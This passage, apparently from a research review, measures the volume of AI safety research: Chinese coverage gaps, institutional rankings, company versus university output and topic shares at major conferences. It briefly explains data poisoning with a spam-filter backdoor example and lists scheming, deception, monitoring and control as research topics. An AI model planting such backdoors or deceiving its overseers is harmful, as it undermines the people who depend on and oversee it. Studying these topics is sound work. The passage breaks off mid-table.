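Because Chinese authors often publish in Chinese, ETO warns against drawing definitive conclusions from the Almanac about China's overall research output.

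For China to match the American total, ETO's corpus would have to be missing about 5,060 Chinese safety articles. If safety makes up the same share of missing Chinese AI articles as of those in the corpus (1.5%), about 343,000 Chinese AI articles would have to be missing, three-quarters as many as the corpus contains.

A gap that large is possible. Before Chinese-language data became hard to get, 26% of the AI publications that Schoeberl and colleagues found in the corpus had a title or abstract in Chinese. If such articles made up the same share of AI research in 2019–2024, and the corpus had lost all of them, it would be missing about 650,000 AI articles. If 1.5% of those were about safety, the missing articles would include about 9,500 safety articles, enough to put China well ahead. The real loss is smaller, because the corpus still has some Chinese-language articles, but the two countries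 would be level if a little over half had disappeared.

The 1.5% is the weakest part of this estimate. Chinese researchers who want an international audience for safety work have good reason to publish it in English, which would make such work rarer in Chinese-language journals. Someone could test this by reading a sample of AI abstracts from those journals and applying ETO's definition. Until then, the American lead is well supported only for research in English.

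A dataset's country counts can also change between releases because its language coverage changes. Our World in Data's *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2025) gives CSET's yearly AI counts for each country, covering publications in English and Chinese. The 2026 release covers only articles with an English title or abstract. Anyone who combined figures for China from the two releases could mistake the change in coverage for a change in output.

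Even with complete data, counting Chinese-language safety research would be difficult because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. According to Sheehan (2024) in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, it can refer to extreme risks from AI, the cybersecurity of AI models, or "content security", which means controlling politically sensitive material. Sheehan writes "safety/security" where the context does not make the meaning clear.

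A search of Chinese journals for "AI *anquan*" would therefore return many articles that few English-speaking researchers would call AI safety. A search for "AI safety" could also miss a paper about keeping AI under human control if its Chinese author translated *anquan* as "security" in the English abstract. ETO's classifier doesn't depend on the phrase "AI safety", so it should be less prone to this problem than a keyword search.

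### Concordia AI's count of Chinese safety papers

Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing, keeps its own database of Chinese papers and uses a much narrower definition than ETO. Its report *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) covers "frontier" AI, meaning highly capable general-purpose models and specialised systems with dangerous capabilities, such as those used in bioengineering.

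Concordia's database includes only papers and preprints that study frontier models and have substantial contributions from Chinese authors. In practice, these models are mostly large models or models for scientific research. Concordia leaves out safety papers on smaller models, which excludes much interpretability research. Because *anquan* can mean either safety or security, it also leaves out most security topics, such as protecting a model's files from theft, but it includes resistance to adversarial attacks and the misuse of AI for cyberattacks or for making biological or chemical weapons. It excludes military systems such as autonomous weapons.

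The 2024 edition counted an average of nearly 15 papers a month over the six months before its publication in May, up from 6 a month over the preceding seven months. That rate is equivalent to about 180 papers a year, less than a tenth of the roughly 2,130 Chinese safety articles that the smooth-growth calculation gives for 2024. ETO's broad definition probably accounts for most of the difference.

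Concordia also identified 11 key research groups. It counted a group as key if at least one of its researchers was among the last two or three listed authors, who usually supervise the work, on three or more papers. Most of the groups were at universities in Beijing and Shanghai, including Tsinghua, Peking, Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong. The others included the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab and teams at ByteDance and Microsoft Research Asia. An earlier edition listed 13, and Concordia attributes the drop to a stricter entry requirement.

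Assigning a paper to a country can be hard. ByteDance is a Chinese company, but researchers in the United States did its safety work. Microsoft Research Asia belongs to an American company. Concordia counts both as Chinese groups, but counting papers by the addresses listed on them could give a different result.

Concordia AI released a new edition on 14 July 2026, according to the archive of its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. Gabriel Wagner, Erik Lindblad, Kwan Yee Ng and Brian Tse wrote the edition, which covers July 2025 to June 2026. They counted 57 papers in April 2026, up from around 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). They also identified 28 key groups, 20 of them at universities, and found that Shanghai AI Lab had co-authored roughly one paper in ten.

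Chinese frontier safety output therefore nearly quadrupled in about two years, from almost 15 papers a month to 57. The first figure is a six-month average and the second covers only April, so a busy April could exaggerate the growth. But the show notes to *Nathan Goes to China*, an episode of the podcast *Cognitive Revolution*, put the database's total at 50 to 60 papers a month by mid-2026, so April does not seem to have been exceptional. The same notes overstate the growth since 2023, because they give "a couple of papers a month" for that year, while Concordia reported an average of 6 for much of it.

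As with the narrow conference counts, some of this increase probably comes from researchers who applied their existing methods to larger models. The 57 papers are good evidence that Chinese researchers now do much more safety work on advanced models, but weaker evidence that China's total safety effort has grown as fast.

Concordia has no matching count for the United States. The host of the podcast estimated that researchers in the United States and other English-speaking countries produce between 50 and a few hundred comparable papers a month. China's output would equal their combined output at the low end of that range and be several times smaller at the high end. A better comparison could use authors' addresses to count how many of the 2,328 safety papers already identified at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS came from each country each year.

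## Which universities, companies and non-profits produce it?

Universities, led by Carnegie Mellon, top the ranking of AI safety producers, but no organisation accounts for much more than 1% of the safety articles in ETO's Almanac. The best-known AI companies publish relatively few papers, although other researchers cite those papers heavily. Non-profits' output is the hardest to measure, partly because some mainly train and mentor researchers who list another employer.

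### The largest producers

ETO ranks organisations by whole counting. The last column of the table is calculated from ETO's figures.

| Organisation | Safety articles, 2019–2024 | Citations per article | Top-cited articles | Top-cited as a share of its articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon University | 646 | 90.3 | 126 | 20% |
| Tsinghua University | 588 | 56.5 | 145 | 25% |
| Chinese Academy of Sciences | 494 | 50.9 | 83 | 17% |
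| Massachusetts Institute of Technology | 452 | 73.5 | 86 | 19% |
| Stanford University | 445 | 71.1 | 93 | 21% |
| University of California, Berkeley | 412 | 84.4 | 87 | 21% |
| Google | 363 | 199.5 | 119 | 33% |
| Georgia Institute of Technology | 358 | 53.0 | 73 or fewer | 20% or less |
| Technical University of Munich | 340 | 27.5 | 73 or fewer | 21% or less |
| Microsoft | 326 | 99.7 | 86 | 26% |

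The Google row has no name in ETO's data, only an American location. It appears to be Google because a similar nameless row heads the company table for autonomy research, and Google is the only company on ETO's list of leaders in that field that the table doesn't name. ETO lists DeepMind, Google's British AI laboratory, separately in the autonomy table. DeepMind isn't among the top ten companies for safety, so it has at most 76 safety articles, and adding them would move Google up no more than one place.

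Tsinghua, in Beijing, has the most top-cited articles, but they average 163 citations each, compared with 366 for Carnegie Mellon's and 540 for Google's. ETO compares each article only with others from the same year, so Tsinghua's average may be lower because its top-cited articles are newer. Tsinghua may also have produced fewer of the handful of papers that nearly everyone in the field cites. Google has the most total citations, with about 72,000 for its 363 articles, while Carnegie Mellon has about 58,000 for its 646.

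The ten organisations have a combined 4,424 articles, about 8% of the roughly 56,000 safety articles in the Almanac. The true share is lower because joint articles are counted more than once. But many articles list no organisation, and if that is true of a third of all safety articles, the top ten could have up to 12% of those that do list one. Either way, output is much less concentrated by organisation than by country, since the United States alone has 21%.

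Safety research is less concentrated by organisation than by country, partly because each country contains many organisations. AI research as a whole is a better comparison. Its ten largest organisations account for at most 7% of articles, so safety research is about as dispersed as the wider field. The seven American organisations in the table account for at most a quarter of US safety articles.

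### Changes between editions

In the 2018–2023 edition, ETO ranked Google first, followed by Carnegie Mellon and Stanford. Tsinghua was fifth, and the other nine in the top ten were American. A year later, only seven of the top ten were American, the Chinese Academy of Sciences had risen to third from outside it, and Google had dropped to seventh.

The rapid growth of Chinese safety research explains some of this, but not why Google fell behind Carnegie Mellon, Stanford and at least two other American universities. The separate entry for DeepMind doesn't explain it either, because adding those 76 articles would still leave Google far behind Carnegie Mellon. ETO's newer edition uses what it calls more accurate data on authors' affiliations. This revision is a more likely cause than a sudden fall in Google's output, because the editions share five of their six years.

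The top-cited ranking has been just as unstable. Google led it in ETO's 2017–2022 edition, Carnegie Mellon in the next and Tsinghua in the newest. The same few organisations appear near the top each time, which is more reliable than their exact order.

### How much of each organisation's AI research is about safety?

The largest producers of safety research are not the largest producers of AI research. In ETO's ranking of organisations by AI articles, nine of the top ten are Chinese and the other is French. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, a national network of research institutes, leads with 25,877 articles, of which 1.9% are about safety. Tsinghua's share is 4.1%, close to the American average of 4.5%. Carnegie Mellon is outside the top ten, so it has at most 8,471 AI articles, the tenth-placed university's total, and its safety share must be at least 7.6%.

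ETO also publishes separate rankings of companies, which allow the same calculation for nine of the ten companies with the most safety articles.

| Company | Safety articles | AI articles | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 241 | 2,673 | 9.0% |
| Google | 363 | 4,575 | 7.9% |
| Amazon | 194 | 2,456 | 7.9% |
| Meta | 124 | 1,746 | 7.1% |
| Microsoft | 326 | 4,641 | 7.0% |
| Nvidia | 83 | 1,614 | 5.1% |
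| Tencent | 162 | 3,410 | 4.8% |
| Baidu | 76 | 1,809 | 4.2% |
| Alibaba | 125 | 3,663 | 3.4% |

The tenth is the German engineering company Robert Bosch, with 93 safety articles. All nine companies in the table exceed the world share of about 3%, and the American companies have higher shares than the Chinese ones. ETO defines safety broadly, so IBM could rank first because of work on explainability and bias in ordinary business software, with little of it about controlling advanced AI. The shares also cover only the research that companies choose to publish.

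OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies most closely associated with AI safety, are not in the top ten, so ETO credits each with at most 76 safety articles. This probably reflects where they publish more than how much research they do. Both put a lot of their work on their own websites, and OpenAlex, one of ETO's five sources, has none of Anthropic's papers.

### Safety organisations at the leading conferences

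These companies are much more visible in the search for safety organisations, which covered the 2,328 safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. Google DeepMind is listed as an affiliation on 107 papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. Together, the three appear on at most a tenth of the papers.

The ranking changes if we count only the papers each organisation led. MATS, a fellowship programme that pairs new safety researchers with experienced mentors, comes first with 48. Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, has 46 and Google DeepMind has 42.

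The rankings differ because the second credits a company with a paper only if its own authors led the work. If one DeepMind researcher joins a team of university authors, the paper counts for DeepMind only in the first. DeepMind led about two-fifths of the papers that list it. The rule is looser for fellowship programmes, which can be credited with a paper even if they appear only in the acknowledgements. A paper by a MATS fellow with a mentor at Anthropic may therefore list Anthropic as an affiliation but count as led by MATS.

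The rule also favours Mila, because the model that assigned the lead organisation was set up to be lenient with organisations other than companies. It credited Mila with some papers that Mila members had only co-authored or mentored. The differences between 48, 46 and 42 are so small that a modest change in the rules could erase them. The second ranking is better evidence that fellowships and research institutes now lead about as many safety papers as the largest company laboratory.

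Neither ranking includes ordinary universities, because they were not on the list of organisations searched for. MATS may well have led fewer papers than Carnegie Mellon or Tsinghua. The large majority of papers now have no connection to a listed organisation or funder.

Even the connected papers did not all come from safety organisations. A professor's paper counts as connected if it thanks Open Philanthropy for a grant, even if the work was done entirely at a university. Open Philanthropy alone appears in the acknowledgements of about a fifth of the connected papers, so safety organisations' own researchers could have written considerably fewer papers than the total suggests.

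### Five companies and six universities

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compares five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). It covers 9,439 papers on generative AI, the technology behind chatbots and image generators, from January 2020 to March 2025.

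Strauss and colleagues found most of the papers by searching OpenAlex for terms such as "language model", "GPT" and "transformer" (the design behind most language models). They added research from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites, then used keywords and a language model to pick out 1,178 papers on "safety and reliability", a broad category that includes bias, privacy and policy. Unlike ETO, they divided the credit for each paper among its authors.

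| | Five companies | Six universities |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and reliability papers | 255 | 438 |
| Other generative AI papers | 1,272 | 3,140 |
| All generative AI papers | 1,527 | 3,578 |
| Safety and reliability's share | 16.7% | 12.2% |

Strauss and colleagues label the second row "All Generative AI", but its figures must leave out the safety papers, because adding the first two rows gives exactly the totals they report elsewhere for all generative AI research. Dividing 255 by 1,272 would therefore overstate the companies' share at 20%. Strauss and colleagues give 16% for companies and 12% for universities in their text, in line with the larger totals.

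The companies' share may be higher because they publish a larger fraction of their safety research than of their work on making models more capable, rather than because they spend more of their effort on safety. The search could also have lowered the universities' share by counting engineering departments' papers on electrical transformers as AI research. Most of the corporate papers (969 of 1,527) come from Google, including Google DeepMind.

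Companies have a much clearer lead in citations. Their generative AI papers averaged 78 citations, against 22 for the universities' papers. In safety and reliability research, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the six universities. Strauss and colleagues tested whether companies simply chose more popular topics. After they adjusted for topic, a corporate paper still had about a 9% chance of being among the most-cited 1%, compared with no more than 1% or 2% for an academic paper.

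A few famous papers strongly affect these totals. The data exclude an OpenAI paper on training language models to follow instructions, which had about 13,000 citations. Including it would have raised OpenAI's total for all its generative AI research, which was 17,709, by almost three-quarters. Citations are also an imperfect measure of a paper's value to safety, since researchers may cite a paper because they use its model or training method.

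### Topics that companies neglect

Strauss and colleagues argue that companies neglect the risks of AI products already in use. They searched all the generative AI papers, not just the safety ones, for words related to eight such risks or settings. Only 4% of corporate papers and 6% of academic ones matched. The percentages in this table are calculated from their counts.

| Topic | University papers | Share | Company papers | Share |
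|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 1.5% | 9 | 0.6% |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 53 | 1.5% | 8 | 0.5% |
| Finance | 36 | 1.0% | 9 | 0.6% |
| Factual and coding errors | 28 | 0.8% | 24 | 1.6% |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 16 | 0.4% | 6 | 0.4% |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 0.4% | 5 | 0.3% |
| Audits and disclosure | 15 | 0.4% | 7 | 0.5% |
| Copyright | 3 | 0.1% | 2 | 0.1% |

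Companies gave clearly less attention than universities to medicine, misinformation and, to a lesser extent, finance. Companies gave about twice as much attention to errors, which include false statements (hallucinations). For the other four topics, the shares are similar and the numbers are small. The table is therefore better evidence that both groups neglect these subjects than that companies neglect all of them more than universities do.

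Strauss and colleagues found a sharper difference in research on ethics and bias, which they say only academic researchers now study. Corporate safety research concentrated on alignment and on testing models, mostly before release. Only four papers in the dataset dealt with moderation and filtering, which block harmful requests or answers in a working product.

They attribute this pattern partly to commercial incentives. A company that publishes a study of how its chatbot manipulates customers gives lawyers and regulators evidence against it, and outsiders can't do the study because they lack the records of what users typed. They also blame the influence of researchers who worry mainly about future catastrophes. Their data show which topics companies published on, but not how much each factor contributed.

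The count also leaves out some relevant work, so the totals for both groups are probably too low. Strauss and colleagues excluded system cards, the documents that companies publish with a new model to describe its tests and risks, although they acknowledge that some cards discuss persuasion. The search terms are narrow too. For medicine they are "hospital", "health insurance" and "clinician", which would miss a paper about patients that used none of these words.

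The earlier *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covered only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, the three companies at the centre of the field. It found 80 of their papers from January 2022 to July 2024 on making AI systems unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse. The study included only papers that appeared on one of the companies' websites or whose first author listed one of them as an affiliation.

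| Approach | Papers |
|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 |
| Interpretability | 19 |
| Robustness | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | 9 |
| Power-seeking | 3 |
| Honesty | 3 |
| Safety by design | 2 |
| Removing dangerous knowledge from models | 2 |
| Models deliberately trained to misbehave, for study | 1 |
| Interactions between several AI systems | 0 |
| Control of models that may be misaligned | 0 |

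Delaney and colleagues explained the pattern by asking how each approach might help a company's reputation, prepare it for regulation or make its products more useful. Training on human feedback does all three, because it makes a chatbot less offensive and more helpful. Research on power-seeking has weaker commercial appeal, since the ability to plan and pursue goals persistently also makes an AI agent valuable.

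They expected three approaches to remain neglected without outside funding: models trained to misbehave, interactions between AI systems, and safety by design, which includes mathematical proofs that a system will behave in certain ways. The list reflects an early period. Anthropic has since published more work on models trained to misbehave, some of it only on a blog that a count of papers would miss.

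### What affiliations miss

A hypothetical paper shows how strongly each institution's credit depends on the counting method. The first author is a MATS fellow who lists a small university as their affiliation and thanks MATS in the acknowledgements. The second author is a Stanford professor, and the third is the fellow's mentor at Anthropic.

| Method | Who gets the credit |
|---|---|
| ETO | One paper each for the small university, Stanford and Anthropic |
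| Strauss and colleagues | A third of a paper each for Stanford and Anthropic |
| Delaney and colleagues | No one, unless Anthropic puts the paper on its website |
| Three-conference count, any affiliation | Anthropic, among the organisations searched for |
| Three-conference count, lead organisation | Probably MATS |

The fellowship gets credit under only one of the five methods, so most counts will understate what such programmes contribute. ETO could also miss the contribution of small non-profits. According to its *Documentation*, it takes each organisation's type from ROR, a public register of research organisations, and gives no type to organisations that aren't listed there. Papers from a new safety non-profit could therefore be in the corpus without being counted as non-profit work.

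Joint appointments cause a different problem. If the Stanford professor also worked part-time at Google and listed both employers, ETO would credit Stanford and Google with a full paper each. Strauss and colleagues assign each author to one organisation, choosing one of the eleven they study whenever they can. Someone who works at both Google and a university outside their sample therefore counts entirely as a Google researcher.

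This rule may be one reason they found "surprisingly little" co-authorship between their companies and universities. Such partnerships are common elsewhere in AI research. *Investigating Industry--Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that Microsoft Research Asia and Alibaba had each published more than 500 papers with academic partners at leading conferences. Tsinghua was among the three universities with the most joint papers and worked especially closely with Microsoft, so the Almanac probably counts some papers towards both Tsinghua's and Microsoft's totals.

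Whether a count includes blog posts can change a company's apparent trend as well as its total. In *how much of ai labs research is safety*, Lennart Finke used a language model to classify the titles of 86 research posts by Anthropic, 59 posts by OpenAI and 233 papers by Google DeepMind. The share about safety fell over time at Anthropic and rose at OpenAI. But a reader pointed out that Finke had not included Anthropic's separate alignment blog, and listed 15 posts that appear only there. Anthropic's apparent decline could be the result of the company moving its safety posts to that blog.

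Another reader objected that the totals are misleading too. DeepMind publishes much scientific research unrelated to chatbots, which lowers safety's share of its papers, while all three companies keep most of their work on improving language models private. Finke agreed that one paper can represent very different amounts of work at different companies and suggested weighting papers by the number of authors. That would help with the first problem but would not reveal the companies' unpublished work.

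Some of that unpublished work is about safety. Delaney and colleagues point out that a company may hold back a method that also makes its models more capable, because competitors could copy it. It may also keep its defences against attack secret so that attackers can't study them. Paper counts are therefore most likely to understate research on robustness. And some researchers don't take the time to write up their results.

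Some evidence suggests that companies have become less willing to publish. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) found that the share of papers with at least one industry author at five AI conferences peaked in 2018–2021 and then declined. Strauss and colleagues found that the number of generative AI papers fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. Output also fell at Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington, which suggests that OpenAlex had not yet indexed all the recent papers. Slow indexing alone would not explain why DeepMind's drop was so much larger, and Strauss and colleagues cite reports that the company was holding back research for competitive reasons.

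## Which topics dominate AI safety research?

Under the narrow definition, interpretability is the largest topic at the leading conferences, followed by work on training models to behave well and on making them misbehave. A broad definition adds fairness research, which would then be a larger topic than interpretability. Research on AI systems that might deceive their developers or escape their control is only a small part of every count that lists it separately.

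### How the Map of Science groups papers

ETO's Map of Science sorts the world's scientific papers into research clusters, which are groups of papers that often cite one another, so nobody has to choose the topics in advance. If a hundred papers on fooling face-recognition cameras mostly cite each other, the software will tend to group them, even if some use the term "spoofing" and others "presentation attack". Earlier versions of the Map used only citations. According to ETO's documentation, the current version also compares the wording of titles and abstracts, and has nearly 92,000 clusters.

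ETO measures a cluster's size by the number of its articles from the past five years. Its growth rating is a percentile, so a cluster rated 90 grew faster over the past three years than 90% of all clusters. A cluster appears in a search for AI safety if ETO's classifier labels at least 10% of its recent articles as safety, so up to 90% of those articles can be about other topics.

Toner and Acharya (2022) set a much stricter threshold than ETO's 10% in the CSET report *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*. They read samples of papers from 13 promising clusters and rejected the five in which less than 40% of the sample was relevant. The estimates for those five ranged from 12% to 28%, so all of them might still have passed ETO's test. One of the five was mainly about interactions between people and robots, and another was mostly about natural language processing.

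A major update to the Map in August 2021 replaced every cluster that Toner and Acharya had studied, although each had a fairly close match in the new version. Cluster sizes from different years therefore don't form a reliable series.

### The clusters ETO highlighted in 2024

In 2024, ETO named five themes among notable clusters of AI safety research: data poisoning, algorithmic fairness, explainable machine learning, gender bias and out-of-distribution detection. These were highlights from a search of the Map for "especially prominent, fast-growing clusters", not a full ranking of safety topics. The search could have missed a very large topic that was no longer growing quickly.

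Data poisoning means tampering with training data so that a model learns the wrong thing. Suppose a company trains its spam filter on messages that users have marked as safe. A spammer could open thousands of accounts and mark every message containing a certain phrase as safe, and the filter would learn to let messages with that phrase through. Researchers call a hidden trigger like this a backdoor. Toner and Acharya found 967 papers in a cluster that covered data poisoning, backdoors, other attacks, and some work on using AI for cybersecurity.

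Researchers in algorithmic fairness study whether automated decisions treat some groups worse than others, and how to correct this. Silva and Oduro mention a deployed health algorithm that referred too few Black patients. Corrections can reduce accuracy, and many papers study this trade-off mathematically.

Researchers in explainable machine learning try to show why a model gave a particular answer. A model that seems to tell wolves from huskies might be detecting the snow behind the wolves. An explanation that highlights the most influential parts of each picture would reveal the mistake. The main cluster on this topic had 3,521 papers in Toner and Acharya's study. In another CSET report, *Who Cares About Trust?*, Toney and Probasco (2023) found that the closest matching cluster in the newer Map had grown rapidly since about 2017.

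Work on gender bias in this part of the Map is about language. A translation program might turn a sentence that doesn't specify gender into "he is a doctor" or "she is a nurse", because those pairings were more common in its training text. According to ETO's *Red-hot topics in AI research*, only 39 of the Map's nearly 86,000 clusters at the time had at least 2,000 articles in five years and a growth rating of 90 or more. One of them was on gender bias in large language models.

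Out-of-distribution detection means detecting when an input is unlike anything in a model's training data. A program that sorts photographs of skin into "harmless" and "cancerous" will give one of those two answers even for a photograph of a carpet, unless it has a way to reject the image. Neither CSET report identified a cluster devoted to this problem. Toner and Acharya left the related term "distributional shift" out of their search because researchers use it in many areas of machine learning. The closest match in Toney and Probasco's list is a cluster on estimating how uncertain a model's predictions are.

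The other four themes all match clusters of papers in Toney and Probasco's list of 18 on "trustworthy AI". In each of the 18 clusters, at least a quarter of the papers used one of 13 terms, such as "privacy" or "robustness". Six of the clusters are about attacks on AI systems, and three of those six are about deceiving face or iris recognition, for example by holding another person's photograph up to a camera.

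ETO's *Who cares about trust?* counted 29,858 articles over five years in the 18 clusters, an average of about 1,660 each. Most were among the fastest-growing quarter of clusters in the Map. The total is close to the 30,000 safety articles in the Almanac at the time, but the two sets differ in scope because several of the 18 clusters are about privacy, which ETO's definition of safety mostly excludes.

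Clustering also makes some topics easier to see than others. Toney and Probasco found that AI papers using the term "reliability" appeared in 15,103 clusters and those using "safety" in 9,120, but those using "fairness" in only 958. Researchers throughout AI try to make their systems reliable, while those who study fairness are more concentrated and cite one another. A citation map will therefore show fairness as a distinct topic but scatter much of the work on reliability, however many papers each has.

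### Robustness, interpretability and reward learning

Toner and Acharya chose three areas of safety research before they looked for clusters: robustness, interpretability and reward learning. Reward learning covers methods that let a system work out its goal from people's behaviour or feedback, so nobody has to write the goal as a formula. For example, a robot might watch someone load a dishwasher and infer that the person wants clean, unbroken plates.

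They used keywords to find 42 candidate clusters, in which at least 5% of papers contained a keyword and at least half were about AI. They kept 13 after reading titles, then eight of those after reading samples of abstracts. The last column below is each cluster's size multiplied by their estimate of the share that was relevant.

| Area | Clusters | Papers | Relevant papers (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
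| Robustness | 3 | 6,154 | About 5,600 |
| Interpretability | 2 | 5,004 | About 4,200 |
| Reward learning | 3 | 4,039 | 2,500–2,900 |

The reward learning figure is a range because the report gives two different relevance estimates for two of its clusters. Toner and Acharya thought reward learning fit the idea of AI safety least well. Much of the work aimed to make robots more responsive to their users rather than to prevent a system from pursuing the wrong goal.

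A single topic, adversarial examples (inputs designed to make a system fail), dominated the results. In one of the first papers on the subject, researchers changed photographs of a school bus and a white dog too slightly for people to notice, and an image classifier labelled both as ostriches. One cluster of 4,406 papers, 29% of the papers in the eight clusters, was almost entirely about such attacks and defences against them. Toner and Acharya suggest that the topic's prestige may have drawn attention away from other robustness problems.

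The mix also varied by region. The United States led in all three areas, but the European Union was a close second in interpretability, while China was much stronger in robustness. Toner and Acharya suggest that European privacy law may have encouraged the interpretability work, because some lawyers read it as giving people a right to an explanation of automated decisions.

Another cluster, of 1,268 papers, covered the future of AI and its risks. It included philosophical work on superintelligence, some technical safety research and a good deal of general futurism. Its most-cited work was Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*. The researchers judged about 41% of the cluster, or roughly 520 papers, relevant to safety, but left the whole cluster out of their main results because it was not primarily technical.

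### Topics at the leading conferences

The two conference studies instead gave each safety paper one main topic from a fixed list. Their totals are similar (2,328 and 2,182 papers), so the columns below are easy to compare.

| Topic | What researchers study | Three conferences, 2019–2026 | Ten conferences, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | What happens inside a model, such as which signals represent a concept | 657 | 761 |
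| Alignment training | Training models to behave as intended, for example by rewarding answers that people prefer | 457 | 398 |
| Adversarial robustness | Making models withstand inputs designed to make them fail | 298 | 127 |
| Red-teaming | Searching for prompts or situations that make a model misbehave | 286 | 422 |
| Safeguards | Defences around a model, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests | 199 | 124 |
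| Scalable oversight | Supervising models on tasks that people can't easily check | 164 | 113 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Testing whether a model could, for example, carry out a cyberattack | 55 | 11 |
| Monitoring | Watching for signs of trouble, for example in a model's written reasoning | 53 | 18 |
| Multi-agent safety | Risks from several AI systems interacting, such as collusion | 45 | 19 |
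| Scheming and deception | Models that hide their aims or mislead people | 34 | 14 |
| Policy, strategy and forecasting | Rules for AI and how its development might unfold | 34 | 27 |
| Agent foundations | Mathematical theory of systems that pursue goals | 27 | 37 |
| Control | Getting useful work safely from a model that may be trying to cause harm | 9 | 2 |
| Model organisms | Models deliberately trained to misbehave, for study | 5 | 3 |
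| Biorisk | Misuse of AI to cause biological harm | 3 | 1 |
| AI welfare | Whether AI systems have interests that matter morally | 2 | 1 |
| Harm and trustworthiness evaluations | Testing models for harmful or biased output | – | 91 |
| Auditing | Checks by outside evaluators | – | 13 |

Interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training account for 72% of Silva and Oduro's safety papers and 60% of those in the three-conference count.

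Red-teaming and adversarial robustness together account for 25% of the papers in both studies (584 papers in one and 549 in the other), although the separate counts for each topic differ sharply. A paper that presents a new attack on a chatbot and a defence against it could belong under either heading, so only the combined figure is reliable. The labels are also reliable for broader groups of topics. Silva and Oduro's two models put 85% of papers in the same group, with a kappa of 0.83, far higher than for their ratings of how central safety was.

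Interpretability may lead partly because Silva and Oduro count interpretability studies of toy models but count papers on most other topics only if they concern a highly capable system.

Control, scheming, dangerous-capability evaluations and biorisk account for only 28 of the papers Silva and Oduro counted (1.3%). Silva and Oduro conclude that the catastrophic risks used to justify the field in public are almost absent from its peer-reviewed research. The same four topics account for 101 papers (4.3%) in the three-conference count. Part of the difference is probably timing, since 43% of the papers in that count come from 2026, which Silva and Oduro left out.

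Both figures understate the attention researchers give to catastrophic risks, because they count only each paper's main topic. A filter that stops a chatbot from explaining how to make a pathogen could count as a safeguard, and a method for detecting lies from a model's internal signals could count as interpretability. The low count for control research is harder to explain this way. One study found only two control papers and the other found nine, though conferences are slow to reflect new ideas. Delaney and colleagues' survey of company papers, which ended in July 2024, found none.

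### How the topics changed between 2020 and 2025

Silva and Oduro found a large shift from understanding models towards attacking and constraining them. The shares below are theirs, and the numbers of papers are calculated from those shares and their yearly totals of 34 and 1,282 papers.

| Group | Share in 2020 | Papers in 2020 | Share in 2025 | Papers in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability and understanding | 55.9% | 19 | 32.5% | About 417 |
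| Attacking, constraining or testing models | 18% | 6 | 60% | About 770 |
| Agent foundations | 17.6% | 6 | 0.6% | About 8 |

The number of papers did not fall in any of these groups. The number of interpretability papers grew about 22-fold, but their share fell because work on attacking and constraining models grew far faster. About as many agent foundations papers appeared in 2025 as in 2020, so the topic "almost disappeared", as Silva and Oduro put it, only as a share of the total.

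The 2020 shares come from only 34 papers, so changing one label would move a share by about three percentage points. The 95% confidence intervals for that year are about 40% to 71% for interpretability and about 8% to 34% for attacking and constraining models. Both 2025 shares fall outside these intervals, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the change. But the intervals don't account for mistakes by the language model that labelled the papers.

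The three-conference count casts doubt on the early interpretability figure, because its largest topic in 2020–2022 was adversarial robustness, not interpretability. The two studies probably treated early robustness papers differently. Many of these papers were about image classifiers, and Silva and Oduro class such work as reliability research. Interpretability's share may therefore have fallen or risen since 2020, depending on whether those papers count as safety research.

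"Constraining" is also a loose description of the second group in the table. The group includes all alignment training papers, which make up a third of it over the whole period (398 of 1,206). Some of that work trains models to follow instructions or reflect people's preferences, which is as much about making them useful as about restraining them.

The growth of research on language models is much clearer. Research on red-teaming, alignment training and safeguards expanded as chatbots came into wide use. In the three-conference count, work on scheming and monitoring grew from almost nothing. ETO's *Hot research topics in AI and cybersecurity* gives a Map of Science cluster on the security and safety of language models a growth rating of 99.97, which puts it among the 50 fastest-growing clusters in all of science.

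### What kinds of evidence the papers use

Silva and Oduro also recorded the methods and evidence in each abstract. A paper could use several kinds.

| Method or evidence | Share of safety papers | Papers (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 2,047 |
| Analysis of model internals | 37.6% | 820 |
| Attacks on models | 21.4% | 467 |
| Studies of people | 1.1% | 24 |
| Deployed systems | 0.8% | 17 |
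| Audits | 0.4% | 9 |

An automated metric is a score that a computer can calculate without a person judging each case. For example, a researcher might send a chatbot 500 requests that it should refuse and have another model count how many it answers. Such tests are cheap to run, and other researchers can repeat them on new models. Researchers can also use them to answer many safety questions, such as whether one defence blocks more attacks than another.

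These tests don't show how much a successful jailbreak would help a real criminal, or how a safety measure affects ordinary users. Silva and Oduro cite studies that found toxicity filters and similar measures harmed racialised users, especially speakers of African American English. A test that counted only how many insults a filter blocked would not measure that harm.

Silva and Oduro see the lack of evidence from people and deployed systems as a sign of a narrow, model-centred field. The figures support that description, but they don't show that safety research is unusually narrow, because Silva and Oduro didn't code the evidence in general machine learning papers, which may rely on automated metrics just as heavily. Even among the ethics papers, 69% used such metrics. The models were also given only abstracts, so they would miss a small user study that appears only in the body of a paper.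 And outsiders lack the usage records they need to study deployed chatbots.

### Why the topic lists differ

| Source | Papers covered | What counts as safety | Leading topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | Large, fast-growing clusters | Broad definition | Five highlighted themes, unranked |
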